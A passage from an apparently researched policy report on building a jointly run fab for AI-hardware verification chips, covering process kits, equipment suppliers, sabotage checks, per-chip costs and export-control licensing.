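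IHP's rule for accepting a wafer sets a clear goal. IHP runs about 50 tests at each of at least nine places on the wafer, and at least two-thirds of the places must pass every test. If each test had an independent 99% chance of passing, a place would pass all 50 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and only about half of the wafers would qualify. If the chance were 99.9% per test, almost all of them would qualify.

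Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the transistors match the simulation models. IHP warns designers not to use the test values for simulation, because some come from simplified equations that make measurement faster. The engineers would have to compare complete current curves with the models at several temperatures, then make working SRAM and run the usual reliability tests.

Large chipmakers typically took two or three years to develop a generation like 130 nm, with experienced teams and a fab already running the previous generation. A new organization would be slower. It might need a year to install its machines and get the individual operations right. Ten full runs in succession, at two and a half months each, would take another two years, and qualification and corrections would take perhaps six months more.

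This rough estimate of three and a half years is longer than the one to two years for the same stages of a licensed transfer. The number of runs is the least certain part of the estimate, and a serious problem with memory could add a year or more. Even a small team of 50 process engineers would put in 175 person-years, several times the 10 to 40 that Petrie and Aarne allow for designing the guarantee processor.

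The organization could save some of this effort by not copying the kit exactly. Once its process was stable, it could measure its own transistors, write its own models and use open software to generate a new layout from the same chip code. The German team used identical code for its second and third designs, even though it changed kits and some of its software. That was an easy case because both kits described the same IHP process. On a different process, engineers would also have to redesign the memory, voltage sensors and random-number source, which depend more on how individual transistors behave.

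### What the open licence covers

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets anyone copy, change and sell the files, and the owner can't revoke it. Inspectors could therefore study and share the cell layouts without the restrictions of a commercial licence. The files come without a warranty, and their owner has no duty to correct them or to help anyone build a fab.

The licence also covers patents that a contributor controls, but only if its contribution necessarily infringes them, alone or combined with the rest of the published work. A table of target voltages is unlikely to infringe a patent on a method of growing oxide, so a fab that used that method would probably need separate permission. The wording was meant for software, so there is some doubt about how far it covers chip manufacturing.

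Patents are a modest obstacle at 130 nm. They generally last 20 years from filing, and the industry began making 130 nm chips in about 2001, so most of the original patents have expired. IHP may have newer patents on its fast radio transistors, which contain germanium, but a digital verification chip doesn't need those transistors. Some patents on 55 nm processes could remain in force longer.

The organization should get written clarification of ICsprout's licence terms before it builds anything on the kit. The notice on the kit's documentation site (ICsprout, 2025) specifies a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and excludes patent rights, but Ecosyste.ms' *ICsprout55 PDK documentation* (2025), a catalogue entry for the same documentation, gives the licence as Apache 2.0.

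No open licence includes the process know-how, which the organization would need years to recreate. IHP might sell it, since Herman lists technology transfer to commercial fabs among the aims of IHP's 130 nm work. Buying IHP's recipe and using its open kit for design and inspection looks much more practical than developing a copy, if the German government would allow the sale.

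## Choosing and buying the equipment

The easiest production line to equip makes 130 to 180 nm chips on 200 mm wafers, because companies in both blocs sell machines for it and there is a large market for used ones. A verification chip would fit better at 65 or 90 nm, but the German security chip was only 11.5 mm² at 130 nm, so a simple verification chip could stay near 25 mm² at that size.

### The machines and their makers

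A production line at these nodes needs two kinds of lithography machine. A KrF (krypton fluoride) scanner prints the finest layers with 248 nm laser light, and a cheaper i-line stepper prints the coarser layers with 365 nm light from a mercury lamp. Nikon sells i-line steppers that resolve lines of 280 or 350 nm, and Canon's current KrF scanner accepts 200 mm wafers, according to the trade magazine AEI. Moving to 90 nm would also require a dry ArF scanner, which uses 193 nm light.

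The table gives a rough count of the kinds of machine in a minimal line. Its last column comes from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*, which estimates Chinese makers' share of the equipment market inside China.

| Step | Kinds of machine | Main makers outside China | Chinese makers | Chinese share in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 2 | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | SMEE | Under 5% |
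| Coating and developing resist | 2 | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN (Japan) | Kingsemi, ACM | About 12% |
| Etching and stripping | 4 | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron | AMEC, NAURA | Over 30% |
| Deposition | 4 | Applied Materials, Lam Research; ASM International (Netherlands) | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC | Over 30% |
| Implantation | 2 | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US); Sumitomo, Nissin (Japan) | Kingstone, CETC | About 12% |
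| Furnaces and rapid heating | 5 | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan); Applied Materials | NAURA | No separate figure |
| Polishing | 2 | Applied Materials; Ebara (Japan) | Hwatsing | Over 30% |
| Cleaning | 4 | SCREEN, Tokyo Electron | ACM, NAURA | Over 30%, with etching |
| Measurement | 7 | KLA (US); Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse, Jingce | About 12% |
| Electrical test | 2 | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US) | Changchuan, AccoTEST | No separate figure |

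That makes 34 kinds of machine. The count looks plausible compared with the 57 machines that India's SCL wants to buy or upgrade, because SCL's tender includes duplicates.

Toolmakers rarely publish prices, but a Chinese contract gives one for a KrF scanner. In December 2025 China's science ministry chose SMEE to supply a scanner that resolves 110 nm lines and aligns each layer to within 15 nm, according to TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025). That is easily good enough for a 130 nm process, which can usually tolerate alignment errors of about 40 nm. TMTPost's *Shanghai Micro Electronics Wins Lithography Machine Contract* (2025) gives the price as about 110 million yuan ($15.5 million). The ministry bought the scanner without competing bids, and most Chinese lithography tenders are for much less, so the price may include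 development work.

The only price available for used machines is an average. ASML sold 38 used lithography machines in 2024, and Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* puts the revenue at €629 million, or €16.6 million each. The average probably includes some immersion scanners, so a used KrF scanner should cost less. SkyWater bought the whole Austin fab, including its machines, for about the price of six SMEE scanners.

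### Chinese, foreign or mixed

A line with no Chinese machines is clearly possible. The Chinese toolmakers SMEE and AMEC were founded in 2002 and 2004, so the first 130 nm fabs ran without their machines. Avoiding American machines would be harder. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, American companies had about 60% of the world market in each of deposition, dry etching and polishing in 2024. Japanese and European companies make most of the alternatives.

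Production lines in China normally mix Chinese and foreign machines. About 35% of the machines installed in Chinese fabs in 2025 were Chinese, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, puts their share of spending at only about 23%, which suggests that the Chinese machines were cheaper on average.

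Chinese machines for several steps are already proven on processes harder than 130 nm. NAURA supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on the 28 nm lines of SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. AMEC has over 8,800 process chambers on more than 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

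Whether a fab could run entirely on Chinese equipment depends on the steps where Chinese toolmakers are weakest, above all lithography. CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) puts China's share of the world lithography market at 0.2% in 2025, compared with 12.6% for polishing machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites a domestic share of 18% inside China, much higher than Yole's figure, but most of that is machines for packaging and older processes.

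A verification fab needs older processes, though, and Chinese toolmakers have progressed quickly there. In 2024 a government list included a Chinese KrF scanner that aligned layers only to within 25 nm and wasn't yet on the market, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. SMEE's dry ArF scanner for 90 nm was in mass production by May 2025. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports that SMEE is also displacing foreign i-line machines. ACM shipped its first machine for coating and developing KrF resist in September 2025, according to Li's *China's ACM ships first KrF coater-developer to logic fab*.

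The production line that comes closest to using only Chinese equipment may be in Beijing. It belongs to the chipmaker Yandong, whose 7.5 billion yuan (about $1 billion) project for 300 mm wafers has an official title that refers to "complete sets of domestic equipment" (stock-exchange filing, 燕东微, 2025). The line began volume production in July 2024, starting with relatively simple products while engineers worked on the complex processes. The title doesn't prove that every machine is Chinese, and the government is aiming for only 70% domestic equipment in mature processes by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

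A line using only Chinese equipment therefore looks possible at 130 to 180 nm in 2026, but a verification fab would be taking a risk by being the first to build one. Many Chinese fabs already use Chinese furnaces and Chinese machines for etching, deposition, polishing and cleaning, with foreign machines for the other steps, and a verification fab could do the same.

A machine's nationality isn't always clear. The main supplier of dry stripping machines, Mattson, is based in the United States but belongs to a Chinese state investor. China's new immersion scanners still contain critical Japanese parts, according to Tom's Hardware, and its dry scanners may too. The parties would have to agree whether a machine's nationality depends on where its maker is based, who owns the maker or where the components come from.

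### New, refurbished or donated

New machines come with a warranty, current software and a supply of parts, but the AI boom has lengthened delivery times. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. Chinese makers also have record orders stretching into 2027, and component shortages may delay deliveries (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*). Much of this demand is for advanced memory and logic, so suppliers might not give much attention to an order for one 200 mm machine of each kind.

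To refurbish a machine, the original maker or a specialist buys a used one, called a "core", then cleans, repairs and resells it. Cores ran short in the late 2010s. Applied Materials' *A Letter from Ali Salehpour* records that over three years the price the company paid for cores roughly tripled, and it raised its refurbished prices by more than 50%. Most of its 200 mm sales then started from a new frame and chambers. ASML and Lam Research also resumed making 200 mm machines, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *200mm Equipment Shortfall*, so buyers no longer depend entirely on old stock. Competition for used machines remains strong, and GII Research, a seller of market reports, estimates that China accounts for nearly 58% of the refurbishment market.

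Buying directly from another fab is cheaper and can be quicker, but the buyer takes the machine as it is. Infineon's *Wafer Fabrication Equipment*, a list of surplus machines, offers a cleaning machine for 150 mm wafers that the company could dismantle in May 2026 and hand over in July. The listed problems include voltage fluctuations, heavily used chemical cabinets and a computer that isn't the original. One of the machine's controllers runs DOS, an operating system from the 1980s, and there are no spare parts.

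A member state might offer to donate machines from a fab it was closing. The organization would still have to pay to move, repair and install them, and often to renew the software licences, which don't always pass to a new owner. A donor could also choose which machine to give and tamper with it unobserved beforehand. For most process steps, a new or factory-refurbished machine is worth the extra money, since the maker will usually promise to supply parts and software for some years. Cheap used machines are more useful as sources of spare parts.

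### One machine of each kind

At 100 wafers an hour, the KrF scanner would need 75 hours to handle a third of the fab's 22,500 monthly lithography passes. Canon's *FPA-3030i6*, an i-line stepper for wafers of 200 mm or less, exposes 130 wafers an hour and would need about 115 hours for the rest. Each machine would be idle for more than 80% of the month, so the fab would not need a second of either for capacity.

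Buying two of each machine would, however, protect against breakdowns. If each of the 34 machines works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all 34 would be working only 17% of the time (0.95³⁴). With two of each, at least one of every kind would be working 92% of the time.

A breakdown is a serious problem only if the repair takes months. After a short one, an underused machine can soon work through the wafers that have queued. Equipment accounts for 75–81% of the cost of the three fab projects whose costs Yandong itemizes, including its own. Duplicating every machine in a $500 million fab would therefore cost about $390 million, or $3.90 a chip if the fab made ten million chips a year for ten years. Adding only a second scanner, at SMEE's price, would cost about 16 cents a chip.

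Stockpiling chips would cost even less. Staff and machines cost about the same whether or not they are busy, so the main added cost of making three months' worth of extra chips would be materials for another 2,250 wafers. At $300 a wafer (an illustrative figure), that is less than $1 million. The organization could then buy duplicates only of the scanner, the implanters and other machines that take a long time to repair. A stockpile wouldn't help in the first months of production, and it would be useless if inspectors found a flaw in the chip's design.

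Buying the duplicate from the other bloc would also protect the fab if one supplier withdrew. It would cost more than buying two of the same model, because engineers would have to qualify both machines and match the second's results to the first's.

### Masks and materials

The main independent mask makers are Photronics in the United States, and Tekscend and Dai Nippon Printing in Japan. SMIC and several other Chinese companies also make masks for these nodes. A mask set for 130 nm might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, or a few cents per chip if it is used to make ten million chips.

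Masks are also much easier to inspect than chips. Lithography machines shrink the pattern as they print it, by a factor of four or five in Nikon's steppers, so a 130 nm line on the chip is at least 520 nm wide on the mask. Without damaging the mask, inspectors can photograph all of it with an optical microscope and compare it with the approved layout. Each bloc could do this with its own equipment, then put its own seal on the mask's box. The organization could therefore buy masks from outside suppliers, as long as inspectors checked every one on arrival and after any repair.

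Photoresist comes mostly from Japan, as lithography engineer @lithos_graphein notes in *Lithography War* (2026). Chinese companies sell resist for i-line and KrF machines and are trying to catch up in the more advanced ArF resist. One of them, Jiangsu Nata, sold just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) of ArF resist in 2024, according to China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*. Resist typically expires within about a year, so the fab couldn't store enough for a long embargo. It should qualify one resist from each bloc early, because a new resist needs new exposure settings.

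Blank wafers are a smaller worry. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and several Chinese companies make them. An order of 9,000 a year is tiny, and the fab could stockpile wafers well ahead. Both blocs can also supply the common gases, but rarer ones sometimes come from only a few plants. Until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which KrF lasers need. A few dozen cylinders could keep one lightly used scanner running for a long time.

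### Checking the machines

The damage a saboteur could do with a machine depends on what the machine controls. A doctored etcher or furnace, like a doctored recipe, could do only crude damage, because it treats the whole wafer alike. A scanner can vary the exposure from one chip to the next, so a doctored one could target individual chips. The tester matters more if it also loads the signing keys, and doctored measuring instruments could hide faults that other machines introduced. Inspectors should concentrate on the scanners, testers and measuring instruments.

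Inspectors could guard against sabotage before delivery by choosing a scanner at random from those a maker had built for ordinary customers. A saboteur would then have to tamper with many scanners to be confident of success. This is feasible with ASML, which sold 152 KrF scanners in 2024, most of them new, but SMEE has probably sold too few of its new model. A used machine from a commercial fab gives similar protection if its owner didn't know who would buy it.

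When the machine arrived, engineers from both blocs could open it together, compare its circuit boards with the maker's drawings, X-ray anything unexpected, and remove modems and wireless parts. They would then erase its computers and reinstall the software from a copy whose hash matched the copies supplied to other customers. Comparing hashes would expose a version altered for the verification fab, but not a flaw the maker had put in every copy. It also wouldn't check programs stored permanently in the machine's chips. Infineon's cleaning machine has been modified and has a replacement computer, so there might be no trusted version to compare it with.

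Equipment makers won't willingly reveal everything. @lithos_graphein writes that ASML's scanners produce a stream of data that even the fabs using them can't see, so inspectors couldn't tell whether it contained only maintenance information or also details of the chips. The fab could keep its machines off outside networks and stop service engineers from taking data away, but the maker might then find faults more slowly. It would be better for the purchase contract to let auditors from both blocs read the data before it leaves the building.

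Buying from both blocs exposes every wafer to two potential saboteurs instead of one, because each wafer passes through every kind of machine. Suppose each bloc independently has a 10% chance of having sabotaged its equipment. The chance that a line contains sabotage is then 10% if all the equipment comes from one bloc, and 1 − 0.9², or 19%, if it comes from both. Mixing can still make the fab safer if one bloc's instruments check the work of the other bloc's machines. In this example, the checks would need to catch just under half of all sabotage to bring the risk back to 10%.

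But each party mainly fears the other bloc's machines. If all the machines on the line came from one bloc, one party would bear the whole 10% risk and the other almost none, and the exposed party would probably refuse. A mixed line exposes both parties to the same 10% risk before any checks, which is a good political reason to choose it.

The measuring instruments are the difficult part of a mixed line. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) names high-end measurement, along with lithography, as a remaining Chinese weakness. But if the fab bought only foreign instruments, China couldn't use its own to check the foreign scanner. The organization should buy instruments from both blocs and measure the same wafers on both sets. This is realistic at 130 nm because the features are large.

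### Cost per chip

If the fab costs *K* to build and lasts *T* years, has running costs of *R* a year and makes *n* good chips a year, each chip costs

$$c = \frac{K/T + R}{n}$$

With $500 million of capital, ten years, running costs of $100 million and ten million chips, the result is $15.

India has set aside $505 million to upgrade SCL. That is close to the assumed capital, but it doesn't pay for a new fab. Mikron's 90 nm project had cost about $550 million by 2012, or roughly $800 million in today's money, for a planned capacity of 3,000 wafers a month.

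No small fab's full running costs are public, but two figures suggest that $100 million is a little high. The Pentagon's programme that includes the DMEA foundry was due to cost $44–48 million a year from 2013, equivalent to about $65 million now. Yandong expects its larger 300 mm fab, at full output, to have annual sales of 8.34 billion yuan, an average gross margin of 27% and depreciation of 2.22 billion yuan. That leaves about 3.9 billion yuan a year in other manufacturing costs, or 12% of the 33 billion yuan investment. The same share would be about $60 million a year for an investment of $505 million and about $95 million for one of $800 million.

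The lower case in the table combines SCL's capital with $65 million in running costs, and the higher case combines Mikron's capital with $95 million. Both assume 25 mm² chips and exclude the small cost of materials for extra wafers.

| Chips a year | Wafers a month | Lower case | Starting case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 75 | $116 | $150 | $175 |
| 3 million | 225 | $39 | $50 | $58 |
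| 10 million | 750 | $12 | $15 | $18 |
| 20 million | 1,500 | $6 | $8 | $9 |

Almost all of the fab's cost is fixed, so the price per chip depends mainly on how many chips the members order. If they bought ten million in the first year of production and three million in each of the next nine, the fab would make 37 million at an average of $31 to $47 each. Larger chips cost more. A 100 mm² chip, about the size of the OpenTitan research layout at 130 nm, would cost $29 from the fab in the lower case, running at 1,500 wafers a month. These prices exclude packaging, inspection and the process licence. The licence would add about 20 cents a chip at the Singapore average and ten million chips a year.

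An ordinary foundry would be far cheaper. Yandong's figures for SMIC, UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in 2023 work out to an average of roughly $2,100 to $3,100 per 300 mm wafer across all their processes. Adjusted for area, that is $950 to $1,360 per 200 mm wafer, or about a dollar a chip.

The joint fab's chips would still be cheap next to the hardware they monitor. A leading AI accelerator costs about $30,000, so the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne thought acceptable would be $300 to $600. That sum must also cover the secure enclosure and its installation, but even a $47 chip would leave most of it. The organization can therefore afford a second scanner and two sets of instruments if they make the parties more willing to trust the chips.

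## Getting export licences for equipment and know-how

A supplier may need a government's permission before it can deliver a machine or share a process recipe. Whether it does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will own and use it, what it will make, and whose technology it contains. The most far-reaching controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its rules may require a licence to export a machine to one buyer but not to another.

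### What the item is

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official US list as it stood in August 2026, has three main categories for lithography machines. The advanced category, 3B001, covers any machine that uses light of a shorter wavelength than 193 nm. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nm or less and align layers to within 1.5 nm. A middle category, 3B993, covers machines that print equally fine features but align layers to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. Nearly all other production scanners and steppers belong to 3B991, the category for ordinary chipmaking equipment.

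The smallest feature is a calculated figure, not a measured one. For a wavelength *λ* and a lens with numerical aperture *NA* (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens accepts), it is

$$\text{MRF} = \frac{0.25\,\lambda}{NA}$$

A lens working in air can't have a numerical aperture above 1, so a dry scanner using 193 nm light can't resolve features smaller than 48 nm. Every dry scanner a verification fab might buy is therefore ordinary equipment.

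| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Typical aperture | Smallest feature by the US formula (nm) | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line stepper | 365 | 0.63 | 145 | Ordinary |
| KrF scanner | 248 | 0.80 | 78 | Ordinary |
| Dry ArF scanner | 193 | 0.93 | 52 | Ordinary |
| ArF immersion scanner | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | Depends on alignment |

Exporting ordinary equipment requires a licence based on its category alone only for a few countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as North Korea. China isn't one of them. Even some older immersion scanners count as ordinary because they align layers less accurately than 2.4 nm, so a 40 nm fab wouldn't necessarily need an advanced machine.

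Some controls apply only to machines designed for 300 mm wafers, which is another reason to choose a 200 mm line. Category 3B994 includes implanters with ordinary beam currents and energies, but only if they are designed for wafers of that size, and several controls on annealing and inspection machines have the same limit. Masks for a 90 nm process may also be controlled. The advanced category includes most phase-shift masks, which sharpen the image by delaying part of the light, if they are for wavelengths below 245 nm. This covers phase-shift masks for dry ArF scanners but not for KrF scanners.

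The inspectors' microscope could be harder to export than the scanner. In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced US controls matching those of partner countries, including one on electron microscopes designed to image chips. This control applies worldwide, so even a shipment to a close ally needs a licence or an exemption. It covers only microscopes that meet all seven of its conditions, which include positioning the chip to within 30 nm and stitching images with an overlap of under 50 nm. Inspectors who want to photograph whole chips could well need such a microscope.

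Know-how has its own codes, which mostly follow those of the equipment or chips it concerns. Code 3E001 covers know-how for advanced equipment, and 3E991 covers know-how for ordinary equipment and chips, so a 130 nm recipe would normally fall under the lighter controls of 3E991. US export rules don't apply to published information such as the open process kits, but they cover the unpublished settings that a licensor would add. A verification chip also encrypts and signs data, so its design could fall under separate encryption controls.

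### Where it goes and what it makes

An ordinary machine may need a licence because of its use. The main rule, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Sellers need a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if they know the item will help make chips at a Chinese factory with an advanced production line. For logic chips, "advanced" means 16/14 nm or smaller, or any process with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.

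A 130 nm joint fab in China would be outside that rule. But sellers of chipmaking equipment and know-how also need a licence if they don't know whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips. A joint fab could show that it doesn't make them more easily than most factories could, because inspectors from the United States would be in the building.

The same rule covers US items used to build chipmaking equipment in China, including ordinary equipment. SMEE, the Chinese scanner maker, could therefore have trouble getting an American part for the fab's scanner even if the finished scanner needed no licence. Another US control applies to military uses in China and covers ordinary chipmaking machines. If the agreement put verification chips into Chinese military data centres, BIS might decide that a fab in China was serving a military use.

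BIS can require a licence for sales to a particular buyer by notifying the seller. It can do this orally, as long as it confirms the decision in writing within two working days. It must cite an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a use the rule restricts. This leaves BIS a lot of discretion, so a favourable classification doesn't guarantee that the fab can still buy the same machine next year.

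### Who owns the fab

Exports to an organization on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS often refuses. SMEE has been on the list since 2022. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that BIS added another 140 entities in December 2024, among them companies in the NAURA group, which makes furnaces and etchers. The list only restricts sales to these companies, so the fab could buy an SMEE scanner, but it would need a licence to send SMEE an American component for repair.

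In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to unlisted foreign companies if listed parties own at least 50% of them. The rule counts direct and indirect holdings and adds together the shares of different listed parties, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS suspended the rule that November. In exchange, China suspended rare-earth controls it had announced in October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

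The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it only until 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions apply only to the listed organizations and addresses, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains. China banned exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to 16 American entities in April 2025 and later suspended the ban. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that this suspension will continue for two months from 10 November. A fab that ordered machines in December 2026 couldn't know which ownership rules would apply when the machines were ready to ship.

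If the United States and China owned the fab equally and China held its half through a listed company, the fab would be exactly at the 50% threshold. It would also reach the threshold if two listed companies held 30% and 20%. The Chinese state itself isn't on the list, so the founding treaty could keep the fab outside the ownership rule, even if BIS brought the rule back, by making the states direct members and barring listed companies from holding shares.

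Other US rules depend on where a buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which can matter more than where the goods go. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications to send some AI chips to China case by case, but it would still by default refuse applications to supply buyers in other countries if their parent company was Chinese (Federal Register, 2026).

These rules weren't written for an organization of states, which has no parent company. For the uses restricted by its main chipmaking rule, BIS presumes approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese entity owns a majority. An organization headquartered in Switzerland with a Chinese share of half or less would qualify if BIS agreed to treat member states like shareholders.

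### Whose technology it contains

US rules also cover some machines that have never been in the United States. A machine can be covered because of the share of its value that comes from controlled American parts, usually more than 25%, or because of the technology used to make it or its components.

BIS added two of these in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). One covers foreign-made advanced equipment bound for China. The other covers even ordinary equipment if it involves an Entity List company marked "Footnote 5", which BIS associates with China's efforts to make advanced chips. Morgan Lewis counts 16 such companies. A single chip can bring a machine under this second test, because BIS presumes that every chip comes from a factory with at least one American tool.

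The US licence requirement has exclusions for suppliers in countries with their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. If the organization hired a Footnote 5 company to run its fab, a dealer based in the Netherlands could still sell the fab a used KrF scanner from there without a US licence, but a Singaporean dealer selling the same scanner from Singapore would need one.

The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own lists. Since 2023 the Netherlands has required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, and in 2024 it added two older immersion models. Japan has controlled 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including immersion scanners, with easier terms for about 40 friendly countries. The EU's common list covers extreme ultraviolet machines, and in November 2025 the EU added equipment such as chip-imaging electron microscopes. None of these lists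 is aimed at dry KrF scanners or i-line steppers, but each government can also stop a sale because of the equipment's military use. In the EU the member states issue the licences, so a German laser and a Dutch scanner could need separate decisions.

China controls exports of materials as well as technology. Holland & Knight (2024) reports that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite after the American measures of December 2024. China later suspended the ban as part of the trade truce. An ordinary silicon fab needs little gallium, germanium or antimony. Rare earths could be a bigger problem, because etching machines often have a protective inner coating that contains yttrium, and China began requiring export licences for yttrium in April 2025.

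Chinese law also counts a transfer of controlled technology to a foreign organization as an export, even when the technology stays in China. So a Chinese toolmaker might need Beijing's permission to share a controlled manual with an internationally owned fab in Shanghai. The United States has a similar rule on sharing know-how with foreign nationals, which mostly affects hiring.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

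The newest American rule mainly concerns advanced AI chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Until then, renting out computing power had not counted as an export, a position that *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces back to 2009.

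The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia Blackwell chip scores about 36,000 (4,500 × 8), so about 333 of them would reach the limit. A verification chip with 1/192 of Blackwell's computing power would score under 200.

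The rule also introduces a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. A joint fab in Singapore could need a licence for the accelerators it uses to test its verification chips, but not for its KrF scanner.

Another part tightens a January 2025 rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025). Under that rule, foundries must presume that certain logic chips are advanced AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*). The November rule leaves some chip designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent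 companies are. One way is to use a designer with approved status, and BIS (2026) moved the deadline for applications to 31 December 2026.

The presumption does not cover a separate verification chip made at 28 nm or above with ordinary flat transistors, but it would cover a guarantee processor built into the accelerator's main chip. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, but this makes no difference to a mature-node fab.

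### One scanner, step by step

Suppose ASML takes back a used KrF scanner, refurbishes it in the Netherlands and offers it to a joint fab in Switzerland that makes 130 nm chips. The United States and China each hold 40% of the organization, and other states hold the rest.

The scanner's smallest feature is 78 nm by the US formula, which makes it ordinary equipment, and it isn't on the Dutch or EU lists either. It probably contains American parts, but even if these bring it under US rules, ordinary equipment can go to Switzerland under those rules without a licence. Neither the organization nor any member state is on the Entity List, and the fab makes no advanced chips. Under current rules, ASML could therefore ship the scanner without a licence.

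Changing one fact at a time shows where this could go wrong.

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The fab is in China | The seller has to know that the factory makes no advanced chips and rule out a restricted military use |
| China holds a 50% share through a listed company | No effect during the suspension; a licence if the ownership rule returns and US rules cover the machine |
| A Footnote 5 company runs the fab, and a Singaporean dealer sells the scanner from Singapore | US licence |
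| BIS tells the seller that this buyer poses an unacceptable risk | US licence if US rules cover the machine |
| The fab wants an immersion scanner that aligns to 1.4 nm | Dutch licence |

Only the last change concerns the machine. The others concern the fab's location, owners or operator, or what BIS thinks of them, and China's membership makes each of these other changes more likely. A Swiss company with purely European owners could buy the same scanner with little risk that BIS would intervene.

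### The chips need permission too

The most serious obstacle may come after the fab is running. BIS's main chipmaking rule also covers "supercomputers" in China, which by its definition include compact clusters of a few thousand modern AI accelerators. A seller needs a licence to supply many kinds of chip, even ordinary ones, for such a machine if the chips are subject to US rules.

US export controls could easily apply to a verification chip made in Switzerland. A separate US provision covers foreign-made chips for Chinese supercomputers if the factory used certain equipment based on American technology. A fab with an etcher from Lam Research or an implanter from Axcelis would probably meet that condition. The organization might therefore need a licence for every shipment to the Chinese data centres it is meant to monitor, even if it needed none to equip the fab.

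BIS refuses licences for Chinese supercomputers by default. It is more flexible if a foreign product outside US control does the same job, but the parties would want the joint fab because they trusted no other chip, so they would have no such substitute. None of the standard exemptions applies. The United States would have to change the rule when it joined the agreement, or the fab would have to avoid American technology. Changing the rule looks far easier, since the United States would presumably want the chips in Chinese data centres as much as the other parties would.

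### Four ways to secure permission

The simplest approach is for each supplier to apply for any licence it needs. This approach could work for a 200 mm fab in Switzerland, because few of its machines would need a licence. US licences normally last four years and specify the goods, the buyer and the use. But BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and so can other suppliers' governments under their own laws. If four governments each had an independent 2% chance a year of cutting off the fab, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

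Standing approval for a named fab would save most of the paperwork. The United States' Validated End-User programme lets American suppliers ship eligible goods to approved sites without separate licences. Foreign-owned chip plants in China have used it with mixed results.

When the United States restricted chipmaking exports to China in October 2022, it gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC permission to keep supplying their Chinese plants for a year. Samsung and SK Hynix received approval with no end date in October 2023, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which makes 28 and 16 nm chips, received the same approval in 2024.

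BIS withdrew these approvals in 2025 with about four months' notice, effective 31 December. It said it meant to let the existing plants operate but not expand or upgrade, and the three companies then obtained annual licences for 2026. Policy Risk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* refers to the three sites in the first announcement, which belonged to Samsung and SK Hynix.

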